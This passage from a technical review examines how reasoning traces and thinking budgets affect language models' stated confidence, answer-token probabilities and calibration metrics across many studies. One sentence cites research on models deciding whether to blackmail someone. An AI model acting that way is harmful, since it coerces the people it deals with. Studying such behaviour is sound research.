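| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.179 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.320 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.206 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.365 | 0.618 |

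Removing the self-assessment made little difference. Removing alternatives and backtracking raised ECE the most, and on TriviaQA it made ECE slightly higher than with no trace.

Removing hedges made ECE worse but improved AUROC. Yoon and colleagues found that without hedges the model stated almost nothing but 95% or 65% confidence on TriviaQA. If it used only those two levels, and was overconfident at both, the published accuracy, ECE and AUROC imply that about 62% of answers had 95% confidence, and about 94% of those were right. The rest had 65% confidence, and only about 38% of those were right. This reconstruction gives a Brier score of 0.151, close to the reported 0.154, so it is probably about right.

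Nearly all of the calibration error therefore comes from the lower confidence level. The model put most of its wrong answers there, which is why AUROC is high, but it labelled the group 65% when only 38% were correct. Relabelling the group as 38% would remove almost all of the error. On TriviaQA the Brier score improved slightly, so the hedges helped the model choose suitable confidence levels more than they helped it tell right answers from wrong ones.

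### Problems with the rewritten traces

For the last edit, GPT-4.1 had instructions to remove hedges as well as alternatives and backtracking, and to keep only details that directly supported the final answer. It is therefore fairer to compare the result with the version that already had its hedges removed. On TriviaQA, removing hedges raised ECE by 0.067, and also removing alternatives and backtracking raised it by another 0.052. On NonambigQA, the increases were 0.067 and 0.079. Hedges therefore seem to matter about as much for ECE as alternatives and backtracking.

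The evidence on AUROC is even weaker. GPT-4.1 received only the part of the trace before the forced self-assessment. If the model then answered without a new self-assessment, the straightened traces should be compared with the second row of the table. On NonambigQA, their AUROC was slightly higher than that baseline (0.728 against 0.718).

GPT-4.1 also changed the factual claims in some traces. In one published example, about which country awards the Order of the Elephant, R1-Distill-Qwen wrote that it didn't recall any order of that name from Sweden or Norway. The version without hedges stated that those countries have no such order. This turned a failure to recall into evidence for Denmark, which made higher confidence reasonable. The straightened version left out the other countries altogether. A model that reads only the case for its answer has less reason to doubt it, even if the original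 search played no special role in forming its confidence.

A further worry is that text from another model is unusual input. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of inserting a thought, such as a doubt, into the traces of models deciding whether to blackmail someone. Sentences written by hand or borrowed from other traces had effects close to zero. Sentences the model produced at that point, found by repeated sampling, had much larger effects. This suggests that foreign edits tend to understate the importance of a thought, which would make the results of Yoon and colleagues conservative. But Macar's team let the models continue reasoning, so they could ignore or correct an odd sentence, whereas R1-Distill-Qwen had to answer from the rewritten trace with little or no chance to do so.

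A cleaner test would sample many traces for the same question and compare the stated confidence in traces where the model backtracked on its own with that in traces where it didn't. Because the model may backtrack more when its confidence is already low, the researchers would also need to sample both kinds of continuation from the same starting point.

### Showing chat models how to think slowly

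In another experiment, Yoon and colleagues avoided rewritten traces by putting three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's thinking in the prompts of three chat models. On TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.135 to 0.091 for Qwen2.5-Instruct, from 0.150 to 0.029 for GLM-4 and from 0.118 to 0.096 for EXAONE-3.5-Instruct. All three models also improved on NonambigQA, where GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.338 to 0.126.

The starting figures come from a two-turn prompt that often made the chat models worse. The examples still lowered ECE and Brier scores for every model on both datasets when measured against the one-turn prompt from the main comparison. AUROC rose in five of six cases but fell from 0.720 to 0.696 for Qwen2.5-Instruct on NonambigQA.

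So chat models can get much of the benefit without further training. The experiment doesn't clearly show that slow thinking is the reason, because it had no control group with three examples of short, direct reasoning. Kadavath and colleagues had already found that worked examples improve the calibration of base models, and examples from a less confident model might teach a chat model to state lower confidence. Lower confidence alone makes it hard to explain the large gain in GLM-4's AUROC on TriviaQA, from 0.631 to 0.796, since lowering all the scores uniformly would leave AUROC unchanged.

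### The early-commitment account

In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) set out the rival explanation, which they call hypothesis lock-in. They assume that the model picks a hypothesis at the start of its trace and that everything it writes afterwards depends on that hypothesis, so the text is likely to support it and unlikely to contradict it. They also assume that the model's stated confidence depends on how consistent the trace looks.

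If a model never revises its first hypothesis, thinking can't affect accuracy, so any rise in confidence widens the overconfidence gap. Suppose the first hypothesis is right on 70% of questions. If generating text that supports it raises mean confidence from 0.75 to 0.95, the gap grows from 0.05 to 0.25. Hiremath and Hiremath accept that this is an idealization, since real models sometimes revise their first hypothesis.

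Their own experiment gives the account little support. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, a chat model, on 47 trick questions. Some wrong answers persisted when the model reasoned for longer, as the account predicts. But ECE fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.015 with heavy reasoning, while the account predicts a rise. They also report an overconfidence gap above 0.25 at every level of reasoning. The ECE and the gap can't both be right for the same answers, because the gap can never be larger than the ECE.

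The results of Yoon and colleagues are a better test. R1-Distill-Qwen's mean confidence fell during the trace, and its AUROC rose. If lock-in alone explained the changes in confidence, mean confidence would have risen as much for wrong answers as for right ones, leaving AUROC flat. The results are strong evidence against that simple explanation, at least for factual questions.

A model might still settle on an answer immediately and then find support for it more easily when it is right. Its confidence would become more informative even though it never seriously considered changing its answer. The Cleisthenes trace fits this explanation. Plotting confidence separately for right and wrong answers at each cut would help distinguish a search for support from real doubt, because a search for support should rarely lower confidence in a wrong answer, whereas real doubt should often lower it. Yoon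 and colleagues report only the pooled metrics.

### Revision or confirmation

Studies of what models do after they first reach an answer mostly find that they confirm it. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. Over 90% of the reflections that followed a candidate answer left it unchanged, and usually under 2% corrected a wrong one. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

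Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, found the same pattern on mathematics, science and general knowledge. In 88% of its traces, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, one of the models they tested, proposed only one answer, which it stated nearly five times on average. However, they did not count tentative guesses such as "maybe it's X", so Pericles would not have counted as a proposed answer in the Cleisthenes trace, even though mentioning him lowered the model's confidence.

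How early a model settles on an answer depends on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activations partway through the trace. On MMLU, where many questions test recall, the probes could often identify R1's answer almost from the start, long before the text revealed it. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the answer emerged gradually in both the activations and the text. Yoon and colleagues used TriviaQA and NonambigQA, which are also recall tests, so they were probably studying confidence on the kind of question where models most often settle early.

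Models do revise their answers while thinking, mostly before they settle on one. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, located the sentence in each trace that most increased the probability of an answer. This probability is a different signal from stated confidence. Before that sentence, models sometimes gave other answers high probability and then dropped them. After it, they often kept hedging and rechecking, with almost no effect on the answer. The sentence came 43% to 68% of the way through the trace for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the test, and 13% to 23% for Gemma 4. The team excluded questions that a model could answer correctly without a trace, so these figures probably understate how common early commitment is.

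Backtracking can be useful for calibration even when it doesn't change the answer, as long as it is more common when the answer is wrong. Several studies suggest that it is. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) found changes of approach in about 6.3% of more than a million traces from small models, and those traces were typically less accurate. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) reports that in 6,000 of Qwen3-8B's attempts at AIME problems, wrong answers came with more revision, especially in late bursts. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and similar steps were about twice as frequent in traces where the probe was not highly confident throughout. These steps are therefore a good reason for a model to lower its confidence, even though they are poor evidence that it has corrected itself.

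Some backtracking may be a result of low confidence rather than a cause of it. Cheng and colleagues found a direction in R1-Distill-Qwen's activations that separates high from low stated confidence. Pushing the activations towards high confidence just after a proposed answer lowered the probability that the next word would be one like "Wait" by 34 percentage points, and pushing them towards low confidence raised it by 40. This suggests that low confidence leads to more checking. Replacing a model's last proposed answer with a hedged version also made it about 30 percentage points more likely to backtrack next, in all three models tested.

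The most direct evidence against Yoon and colleagues comes from two small models that handle images. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) asked the models how confident they were just before and just after each "wait" or "let me recheck". Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct's confidence changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases. For a version of the model with extra calibration training, the change was that small in 49% of cases. Neither model generally became less confident.

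Yang's team also found that hiding the whole trace returned confidence to its original level or higher, and concluded that the models make little use of their traces. The result doesn't establish this, because R1-Distill-Qwen is also more confident without its trace, and in an overconfident model this may mean that the trace usefully lowers confidence. The weak response to hesitation is stronger evidence, but Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct is a chat model, and the chat models that Yoon and colleagues tested showed no steady improvement either. Running the before-and-after test on 32B reasoning models would show whether the dip at Pericles is typical.

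## What a larger thinking budget does to stated confidence

A larger thinking budget does not reliably improve a reasoning model's stated confidence. When it does, most of the gain comes from the first few hundred tokens, which help the model give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Beyond that, more thinking can raise confidence in right and wrong answers alike, and an overconfident model's calibration then improves only if its accuracy rises more than its confidence does.

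Researchers control the thinking budget differently in closed and open-weight models. Makers of closed models offer effort levels, such as low, medium and high, or a cap on thinking tokens, which the model may not reach. With open-weight models, researchers can enforce a length through budget forcing, a technique introduced with the model s1. If the model produces the marker that ends its thinking too early, the software removes the marker and adds the word "Wait". If the model reaches the limit, the software ends the trace and makes the model answer.

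### Higher effort on science and factual questions

Mei and colleagues ran o3-mini at OpenAI's three effort levels. They estimated how many thinking tokens each level corresponded to, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet those numbers as budgets, and averaged the two models' results.

On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, raising effort from low to high increased accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. Neither changed much on StrategyQA, where accuracy was already fairly high. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that GPT-4 had each answered incorrectly at least once, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose much more. Averaged over all the benchmarks, higher effort improved calibration, although the paper's abstract says that reasoning models become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning.

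The abstract is easier to defend if it refers only to confidence. If the models were overconfident in every bin, their mean confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. On GPQA, that sum rose by 5.3 points if both figures are percentage points, so mean confidence rose by about 5 points while accuracy rose by about 11. On SimpleQA, accuracy and ECE both rose, so confidence rose too under the same assumption. Higher effort therefore seems to have made the models more confident on both tests. Calibration improved on GPQA because thinking also produced many more right answers. Thinking mostly couldn't do that on SimpleQA, because a model can't work out an obscure date it never learned.

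The distribution of answers fits this account. As effort increased, more answers had a stated confidence between 85% and 100%, and accuracy fell in parts of that range, such as the 90–95% bin, probably because less reliable answers had moved into bins that once held only more reliable ones.

The models followed the required answer format less often at higher effort, especially on GPQA, so the comparison uses slightly different sets of answers for the three effort levels. If the format failures were mostly on hard questions, high effort would look more accurate and better calibrated than it was.

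### Questions the models always got wrong

Mei and colleagues also looked separately at questions that the models missed at every effort level. Because every answer to these questions is wrong, ECE equals the mean confidence. From low to high effort, it rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so both models became more confident in their wrong answers.

Rising confidence in wrong answers harms anyone relying on them, but questions the models always got wrong can only show this harm, never a benefit. Judging the overall effect also requires the change in confidence on questions the models got right at every level. There, ECE is 1 minus the mean confidence, so the same rise would count as an improvement. If o3-mini's confidence rose by 7 points on both sets, more thinking made the model no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If it rose by 15 points on the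 questions it always got right, its confidence became more useful, despite the higher ECE on its failures. A rise that large is unlikely, because a model that already states 90% or more for most of its right answers has little room to go higher.

The set also leaves out every question that extra thinking fixed, so it contains only the models' mistakes that extra thinking was least likely to correct.

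In the published version of their study, Mei and colleagues suggest that, on hard problems, the model's token distribution collapses towards the most likely path, which raises confidence without raising accuracy. This explanation resembles the early-commitment account. However, they couldn't observe such a collapse because token probabilities weren't available for the closed models they tested. The experiment by Hiremath and Hiremath can't establish whether this collapse occurs either, since they set budgets only through the wording of the prompt and their calibration figures are inconsistent.

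### The first few hundred tokens

*Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) reports results far more favourable to thinking. Podolak and Verma used budget forcing on R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, with 270 questions from TriviaQA, SimpleQA, AIME, GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MMLU with the answer options removed. The model gave each answer with a confidence between 0% and 100%. When thinking increased from almost none to 100–500 tokens, accuracy rose from 41% to 63%, and AUROC rose from 0.56, barely better than guessing, to 0.80.

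For comparison, Podolak and Verma used semantic entropy, a measure related to agreement among answers. They sampled ten short answers without thinking, grouped those with the same meaning and measured how widely the answers were spread over the groups. The table compares the methods using similar amounts of compute.

| Questions | Confidence signal | Tokens per question | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
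| Factual | Stated, no thinking | 16 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| | Stated, short trace | 223 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| | Semantic entropy | 177 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| Mathematics | Stated, no thinking | 15 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| | Stated, short trace | 222 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| | Semantic entropy | 241 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

The factual results are the most informative because accuracy hardly changed, so the large gain in AUROC can't be a side effect of getting more questions right. The gain also agrees with the experiment in which Yoon and colleagues cut the same model's traces short and found that AUROC was higher when they kept more of the trace.

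But AUROC doesn't measure the overall level of confidence, which remained far too high. After a few hundred tokens of thinking, the model's confidence averaged about 95% when it was right and 80% when it was wrong. At 63% accuracy, this gives a mean confidence of about 89% and an overconfidence gap of about 26 points. These confidence scores are useful for choosing which answers to double-check, but it would be badly misleading to read 80% confidence as an 80% chance of being right.

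The prompt probably also helped, because it included instructions to keep re-evaluating confidence while thinking, consider missing information, and try not to overestimate. A longer trace gave the model more room to follow those instructions, so the gains may be smaller with an ordinary prompt. Yoon and colleagues found that a forced self-assessment made little difference, but their self-assessment was a single passage at the end of the trace.

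### Adding "Wait" to a finished trace

Yoon and colleagues also tried to extend the benefit by adding "Wait" to finished traces and letting the models think for more rounds. On NonambigQA, this did not reliably improve the Brier score. They concluded that calibration depends more on the quality of thinking than on its quantity.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments started at different points. Podolak and Verma started from no thinking, and most of their gain came early. Yoon and colleagues started from where the model had chosen to stop. A finished trace about a simple fact may be only a few hundred tokens long, so their experiment probably began after most of the early gain had occurred.

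Podolak and Verma, however, report that AUROC on factual questions kept improving as they forced still longer traces. The choice of metric might explain the disagreement. If forced thinking separated right from wrong answers more clearly but also raised confidence in both, AUROC would rise while the Brier score, which penalizes overconfidence, could stay flat.

Podolak and Verma found that confidence in wrong answers fell with more thinking, while Mei and colleagues found that it rose. Differences between the models and the prompts are a likelier explanation than differences in the amount of thinking. Even within Mei and colleagues' study, o3-mini's increase was more than three times Claude's. The amount of thinking could explain the conflict if doubts came up early in a trace and later thinking mostly confirmed the answer, so that confidence in wrong answers fell and then rose. But Podolak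 and Verma found that the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers kept growing with the budget for all five sources of questions, though the results for each source were noisy.

### Reading the trace with another model

Podolak and Verma argue that R1-Distill-Qwen's stated confidence merely summarizes the alternatives that came up in the trace, and that the model has no hidden estimate of its uncertainty to report. If so, another model should be able to recover the same information by reading the trace.

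GPT-4o-mini, a small chat model, read the traces, listed the candidate answers, and then predicted with a single letter which one R1-Distill-Qwen would choose. The uncertainty score was the entropy, or spread, of GPT-4o-mini's probabilities over the letters. At about 3,400 tokens of thinking, this score had an AUROC of 0.841 for detecting R1-Distill-Qwen's mistakes, almost the same as the 0.851 for R1-Distill-Qwen's own stated confidence.

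The set-up gave GPT-4o-mini an unfair hint, because the prompt that produced the list of candidates required the correct answer to be included even if the trace never mentioned it. This added nothing when R1-Distill-Qwen was right, since its answer was already on the list, but it guaranteed a correct rival whenever R1-Distill-Qwen was wrong. GPT-4o-mini could recognize that rival and give it some probability, which would raise the entropy on the questions R1-Distill-Qwen got wrong. The traces also contained explicit remarks about confidence, because the original prompt had asked for them. In one published trace, the model writes that its confidence is high and explains why, which a reader could use without a list of alternatives.

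Even without these problems, the result would not rule out an internal sense of uncertainty. The two scores were about equally good at finding mistakes, but their rank correlation was only 0.57, so answers that were doubtful by one score were often not doubtful by the other. Internal uncertainty could also cause the model to write down alternatives. Cheng and colleagues' experiments on R1-Distill-Qwen support this, since pushing its activations towards low confidence made the model more likely to backtrack. The trace clearly contains useful information about confidence, but the experiment doesn't show that this information originates there.

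### Predicting experts' confidence

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reaches the most negative conclusion about thinking budgets, that larger ones consistently impair calibration. The researchers varied the budget of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0 to 24,576 tokens. Their main test used 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists label many of their findings with low, medium, high or very high confidence. The researchers hid each statement's label and asked the model to guess it.

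They scored the labels from 0 to 3 and compared the average guess with the average true label. The model's guesses were 6% too high with no thinking and 21.3% too high with 384 thinking tokens. In a second set, the model guessed how experts rated the strength of the evidence that various substances and exposures cause cancer. There, the overestimate grew from 15.6% to 35.6% by 320 tokens.

But the model never stated how likely its own answer was to be right. It could be almost certain that the IPCC had rated a finding "low confidence", or have no idea and guess "very high". The experiment measures bias in the model's guesses about scientific evidence, not the calibration that the other studies measure. This bias matters to people who ask a chatbot how solid a scientific claim is, but it doesn't show that thinking makes a model overestimate its chance of being correct.

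The results also do not support a steady decline as the budget grows. The overconfidence figures that Lacombe and colleagues quote stop at 384 tokens, less than 2% of the maximum. Accuracy on the climate statements rose from 41.7% with no thinking to a peak of 45.0% at 64 to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget. The early rise is ten more correct labels out of 300, which could easily be chance. Gemini's budget is a cap, and the model is unlikely to need 24,576 tokens to label one sentence, so the largest budgets may have produced traces of similar length.

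Web search helped much more than thinking, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the climate statements from 48.7% to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that the model lacked information more than thinking time. That is plausible, but the reports containing the labels are online, so the model may have looked up the answers.

### Asking for a range instead of a percentage

Models can also express confidence as a range around an estimate. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked models for 95% intervals, which should contain the true value 95% of the time. Because the confidence level is fixed, a less certain model should give a wider range. The 400 questions covered statistics on personality traits, health and jobs, such as the percentage of Germans who score extremely high on conscientiousness. The researchers had calculated the true values from raw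 data.

Nine reasoning models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were tested, mostly at three effort levels. Their intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and effort level. Two models without thinking, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat, were about as overconfident.

Effort had no significant effect on how often the intervals contained the truth when the nine reasoning models were pooled (p = 0.25). With several thousand answers, the test would probably have detected a shift of more than a few percentage points, although opposite changes in different models could have cancelled out. The width of the intervals divided by the size of the estimates increased with effort (p = 0.001). This may mean that the models became slightly less confident, the opposite of what Mei and colleagues found, but lower estimates would also have increased the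 ratio.

Missing answers complicate the comparison between effort levels. At low effort, DeepSeek-Reasoner used up its 2,000 tokens while still thinking and gave no usable answer to 88.8% of the questions. Gemini 3 Pro gave no usable answer to 21.5% of the questions at low effort but answered all of them at high effort, and its median error rose from 15.9% at low effort to 20.9% at high effort. Hobor and colleagues attribute the better results at low effort to the models answering an easier set of questions. Comparing results only on the questions that a model answered at every level would remove this problem.

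More effort made some models more accurate. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 70.6% at low effort to 39.0% at medium and 37.3% at high, while Claude Opus 4.5's stayed at about 23% at all three levels. Overconfidence depended much more on the model than on effort. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained the truth 42.6% of the time, compared with only 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Hobor's team largely corrected the overconfidence afterwards with conformal prediction, which uses questions with known answers to calculate how much to widen the intervals. The intervals typically had to be two to five times as wide. The team also cites a similar result from OpenEstimate, a test of numerical estimation in which changing the effort level made little difference to the quality of six frontier models' estimates.

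### Using the budget to decide when to answer

More thinking can be valuable even if confidence remains imperfect, as long as it helps a model decide when to answer. Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025) tested this in *Is That Your Final Answer?* on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. They forced R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and s1-32B to think for between 500 and 8,000 tokens, and accepted an answer only if the model's confidence in it exceeded a threshold. They measured confidence by answer-token probability, so the results don't directly apply to stated confidence.

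R1-Distill-Qwen's average confidence in its correct answers rose with the thinking budget, even as it solved more problems. When the model answered only if its confidence reached 0.95, it gave few answers at small budgets, but those were very accurate. At larger budgets it gave more answers, sometimes with lower accuracy. Jurayj and colleagues point out that this drop doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse, because it was attempting problems it had previously skipped.

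To weigh these effects, they scored a right answer as 1, no answer as 0 and a wrong answer as a loss of $k$ points. If the chance of being right is $p$, answering is worthwhile when

$$p - k(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{k}{k+1}$$

The model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 50% when a wrong answer loses 1 point, or above about 95% when it loses 20. With the 20-point penalty, an overconfident model that claims to be 97% sure but is right 80% of the time would lose 3.2 points per answer on average.

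With a penalty of 1 point, both models did much better with the 0.95 threshold than when they answered everything. They did about equally well when they had to answer every problem, but when they could decline, R1-Distill-Qwen did substantially better than the other model at larger budgets.

These results may arise because, in this range, a larger budget mostly lets the model complete its solution. After 500 tokens on a hard competition problem, a model has often not finished working, so low confidence is appropriate. Even the maximum of 8,000 tokens is only a quarter of what Zeng and colleagues allowed on AIME. Yoon and colleagues tested a different intervention, making the model continue after it had finished.

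A change in thinking budget may matter less when the right response is to decline to answer. *TRAPSBench* (2026) tests whether models decline unanswerable questions about videos, and reducing one model's reasoning budget barely changed its score. However, the benchmark doesn't measure stated confidence.

### Why long traces go with low confidence

Zeng and colleagues seem to have found the opposite of Mei and colleagues' result. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond and SuperGPQA, longer traces came with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence. Confidence fell especially far for R1. ECE showed no clear trend up to about 10,000 tokens. Beyond that, it rose modestly for the smaller models but stayed lower for R1, probably because R1's confidence fell further.

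In that analysis, the models chose how long their traces were. A hard question tends to produce a long trace, a wrong answer and low confidence, so these would occur together even if the extra length had no effect on confidence. A researcher who raises the budget lets the model think longer about the same questions, so difficulty stays constant.

Both patterns can appear in the same model. Suppose, for example, a model answers equal numbers of easy and hard questions under two thinking budgets.

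| Budget | Questions | Tokens used | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Easy | 500 | 90% | 90% |
| | Hard | 4,000 | 60% | 50% |
| Large | Easy | 1,000 | 92% | 90% |
| | Hard | 8,000 | 70% | 52% |

Within either budget, longer traces have lower confidence, as Zeng and colleagues found. But the larger budget raises confidence on both kinds of question, taking the mean from 75% to 81%. Accuracy rises only from 70% to 71%, so the overconfidence gap doubles from 5 to 10 points, much like the SimpleQA result. If the larger budget had instead raised accuracy on the hard questions to 70%, with the same change in confidence, the gap would have shrunk to 1 point, much like the GPQA result.

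*CALIBER* (2026) describes a method for training models to state confidence both before and after thinking. It notes that a model can estimate only its chance of solving the question before thinking, but can assess a particular answer afterwards. When a model sets its own trace length, that length partly reflects the model's estimate of how solvable the question is, so it can serve as a rough confidence score. Forcing every trace to the same length would remove that signal.

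Zeng and colleagues' result is therefore not evidence that longer thinking makes a model more cautious, or that cutting traces short would raise confidence. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question would control for difficulty, but an attempt may also run long because it is going badly. A better way to isolate the effect of length is to assign budgets at random and report stated confidence separately for right and wrong answers at each budget.

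## Why answer probabilities lose information after reasoning

Thinking can make a model's stated confidence more reliable, but it usually makes answer-token probability less reliable, because the model has normally reached a conclusion in its reasoning trace before it writes the final answer.

### Where the uncertainty goes

Suppose a model answers the same multiple-choice question many times and reaches A in 60% of its traces, B in 25% and C in 15%. A trace that reaches A ends with something like "so it must be A". In training text, an answer that follows such a sentence almost always agrees with it, so the model gives A a probability of about 99%. After a trace that reaches B, it gives B about 99%.

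The final probability is P(answer | question, trace), the chance of writing an answer after one particular trace. The chance of ending up with that answer before any trace exists is P(answer | question), an average over all the traces the model might write:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid q)\,P(a \mid q, r)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $r$ a trace and $a$ an answer. For A, the sum is 0.6 × 0.99 plus a tiny amount from the other traces, or about 0.60. The answer is still uncertain before the trace, but nearly all of that uncertainty is about which trace the model will write. The answer's entropy is about 1.4 bits before the trace and 0.1 bits after it.

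On an easier question, where every trace reaches A, the final probability would also be about 99%, so someone who sees one trace per question can't use that probability to tell the two questions apart. Counting the answers from ten traces per question would help, because only about six of the ten would be A on the harder question. Averaging the final probabilities wouldn't help, because each is about 99% for whichever answer its trace reached.

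The 99% is an accurate prediction of the next word and is misleading only when someone reads it as the chance that the answer is right. When a model answers with a single letter and no reasoning trace, that letter's probability has to reflect all of the model's uncertainty about the question, so it can work well as a confidence score.

### Measurements on questions about images

In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) measured this effect in vision-language models and called it implicit answer conditioning. They ran four chat models of 4 to 32 billion parameters with and without a prompt to reason step by step. They also compared one of these, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, with Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a reasoning model built on the same base. The questions covered pet breeds (Oxford-IIIT Pet), general knowledge about pictures (OK-VQA), visual mathematics (MathVista) and expert-level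 exams presented as images (MMMU-Pro-Vision).

They scored each confidence signal with the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). To calculate it, one discards answers starting with the least confident and plots the error rate as more are removed. A good signal removes wrong answers early, so its error rate falls faster than if the answers were discarded at random. PRR compares that advantage with the advantage of a perfect ranking:

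$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{area between the random curve and the signal's curve}}{\text{area between the random curve and the perfect curve}}$$

PRR is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a random one, and negative for one that is worse than random. Like AUROC, it depends only on the order of the scores.

The table gives the PRR of three signals. Sequence probability multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, averaged over the answer. Agreement uses ten samples.

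| Questions | Signal | Chat model, direct | Chat model, step by step | Thinking model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | Sequence probability | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.120 |
| | Token entropy | 0.735 | 0.205 | 0.086 |
| | Agreement | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.223 |
| OK-VQA | Sequence probability | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.110 |
| | Token entropy | 0.510 | 0.174 | 0.065 |
| | Agreement | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.502 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | Sequence probability | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.357 |
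| | Token entropy | 0.479 | 0.376 | 0.403 |
| | Agreement | 0.107 | 0.434 | 0.455 |
| MathVista | Sequence probability | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 |
| | Token entropy | 0.413 | 0.171 | −0.056 |
| | Agreement | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |

On pet breeds, the PRR of token entropy fell from 0.735 for direct answers to 0.086 for the thinking model. A step-by-step prompt lowered it to 0.205 without changing the weights, so the reasoning trace alone could account for most of the loss. Accuracy stayed between 76% and 80%, so a change in the difficulty of the remaining mistakes probably doesn't explain the drop. On MathVista, the thinking model was 17 points more accurate than the chat model answering directly, but its token entropy ranked answers slightly worse than chance.

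The result holds for other models too. Reasoning step by step lowered the PRR of sequence probability in all 16 combinations of chat model and dataset. It also worsened the calibration of sequence probability in 13 of the 16. For example, InternVL3-9B's ECE on MathVista rose from 0.047 to 0.200.

On pet breeds, reasoning step by step lowered agreement's PRR for all four chat models, although it raised PRR in the 12 other combinations. Welch and colleagues are therefore too generous in describing agreement as reliable throughout. Breed recognition gains little from reasoning, and for Qwen3-VL-8B the best signal on this task was the token entropy of a direct answer.

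Some probability measures also improved. On MMMU-Pro-Vision, the PRR of Monte Carlo sequence entropy, which averages the negative log-probability of ten sampled answers, rose from 0.447 for the chat model's direct answers to 0.556 for the thinking model, higher than agreement's 0.455. These questions are hard, and the thinking model's traces averaged about 1,900 tokens. Some traces may have ended without a firm conclusion, leaving the model to partly guess the final letter. A low probability for that letter would then have indicated that the answer was more likely to be wrong.

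### Hiding the answer in the trace

To test whether the conclusion in the trace causes the loss, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 OK-VQA questions where Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct's trace mentioned its eventual answer. They masked every exact mention of that answer and recalculated its probability, leaving the answer itself, and therefore accuracy, unchanged. The PRR of sequence probability rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 for direct answers. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210.

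On MathVista, masking the answer raised PRR only from 0.115 to 0.200, closing about a fifth of the gap with direct answers (0.522). Random masking lowered it to −0.032. Welch and colleagues suggest that masking removes tokens that a mathematical argument needs. A calculation can also reveal its result without stating it, since a model can infer "17" from "12 + 5 =". The masking results are therefore strong evidence for the explanation on short factual answers, but weaker evidence on mathematics.

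Other results also suggest that repeating an answer raises its probability. Answers that appeared more often in the trace had higher probability, even among wrong answers. Longer traces were associated with lower probability, so length alone doesn't explain the inflation. When Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct reasoned and answered 200 MathVista questions again in the same conversation, the probability of its answer rose to almost 1 after a single repetition.

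On MathVista, the probability of the final answer also rose at nearly the same rate whether the trace ended in a right or wrong answer. Equal gains for every answer wouldn't change the ranking, but probability can't exceed 1, so an answer that starts at 0.95 can gain at most 0.05, while one that starts at 0.40 can gain up to 0.60. Answers that started far apart end up close together near 1, where small differences carry little information.

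### Evidence from text-only models

The answer probabilities of text-only models often lose information in the same way. In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) gave seven chat models the MMLU questions twice, asking first for just a letter and then for reasoning followed by a letter. Reasoning raised the probability of the chosen option, and raised it more for wrong answers than for right ones. ECE rose for five of the seven.

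Fu's team also looked only at questions where a model chose the same option both times, which holds accuracy fixed. On these questions, ECE rose for all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's overall ECE fell slightly, from 0.13 to 0.11, so its higher accuracy probably hid the inflation. The team suggests the same cause as Welch and colleagues but did not test it by masking.

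*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar loss in a reasoning model. When R1-Distill-Llama-8B reasoned before answering MMLU questions, the entropy of its probabilities over the options fell by 87%, and their AUROC for detecting mistakes fell from 0.718 to 0.642. The comparison is imperfect because accuracy also rose, from 55% to 77%, which changed the set of mistakes to be detected.

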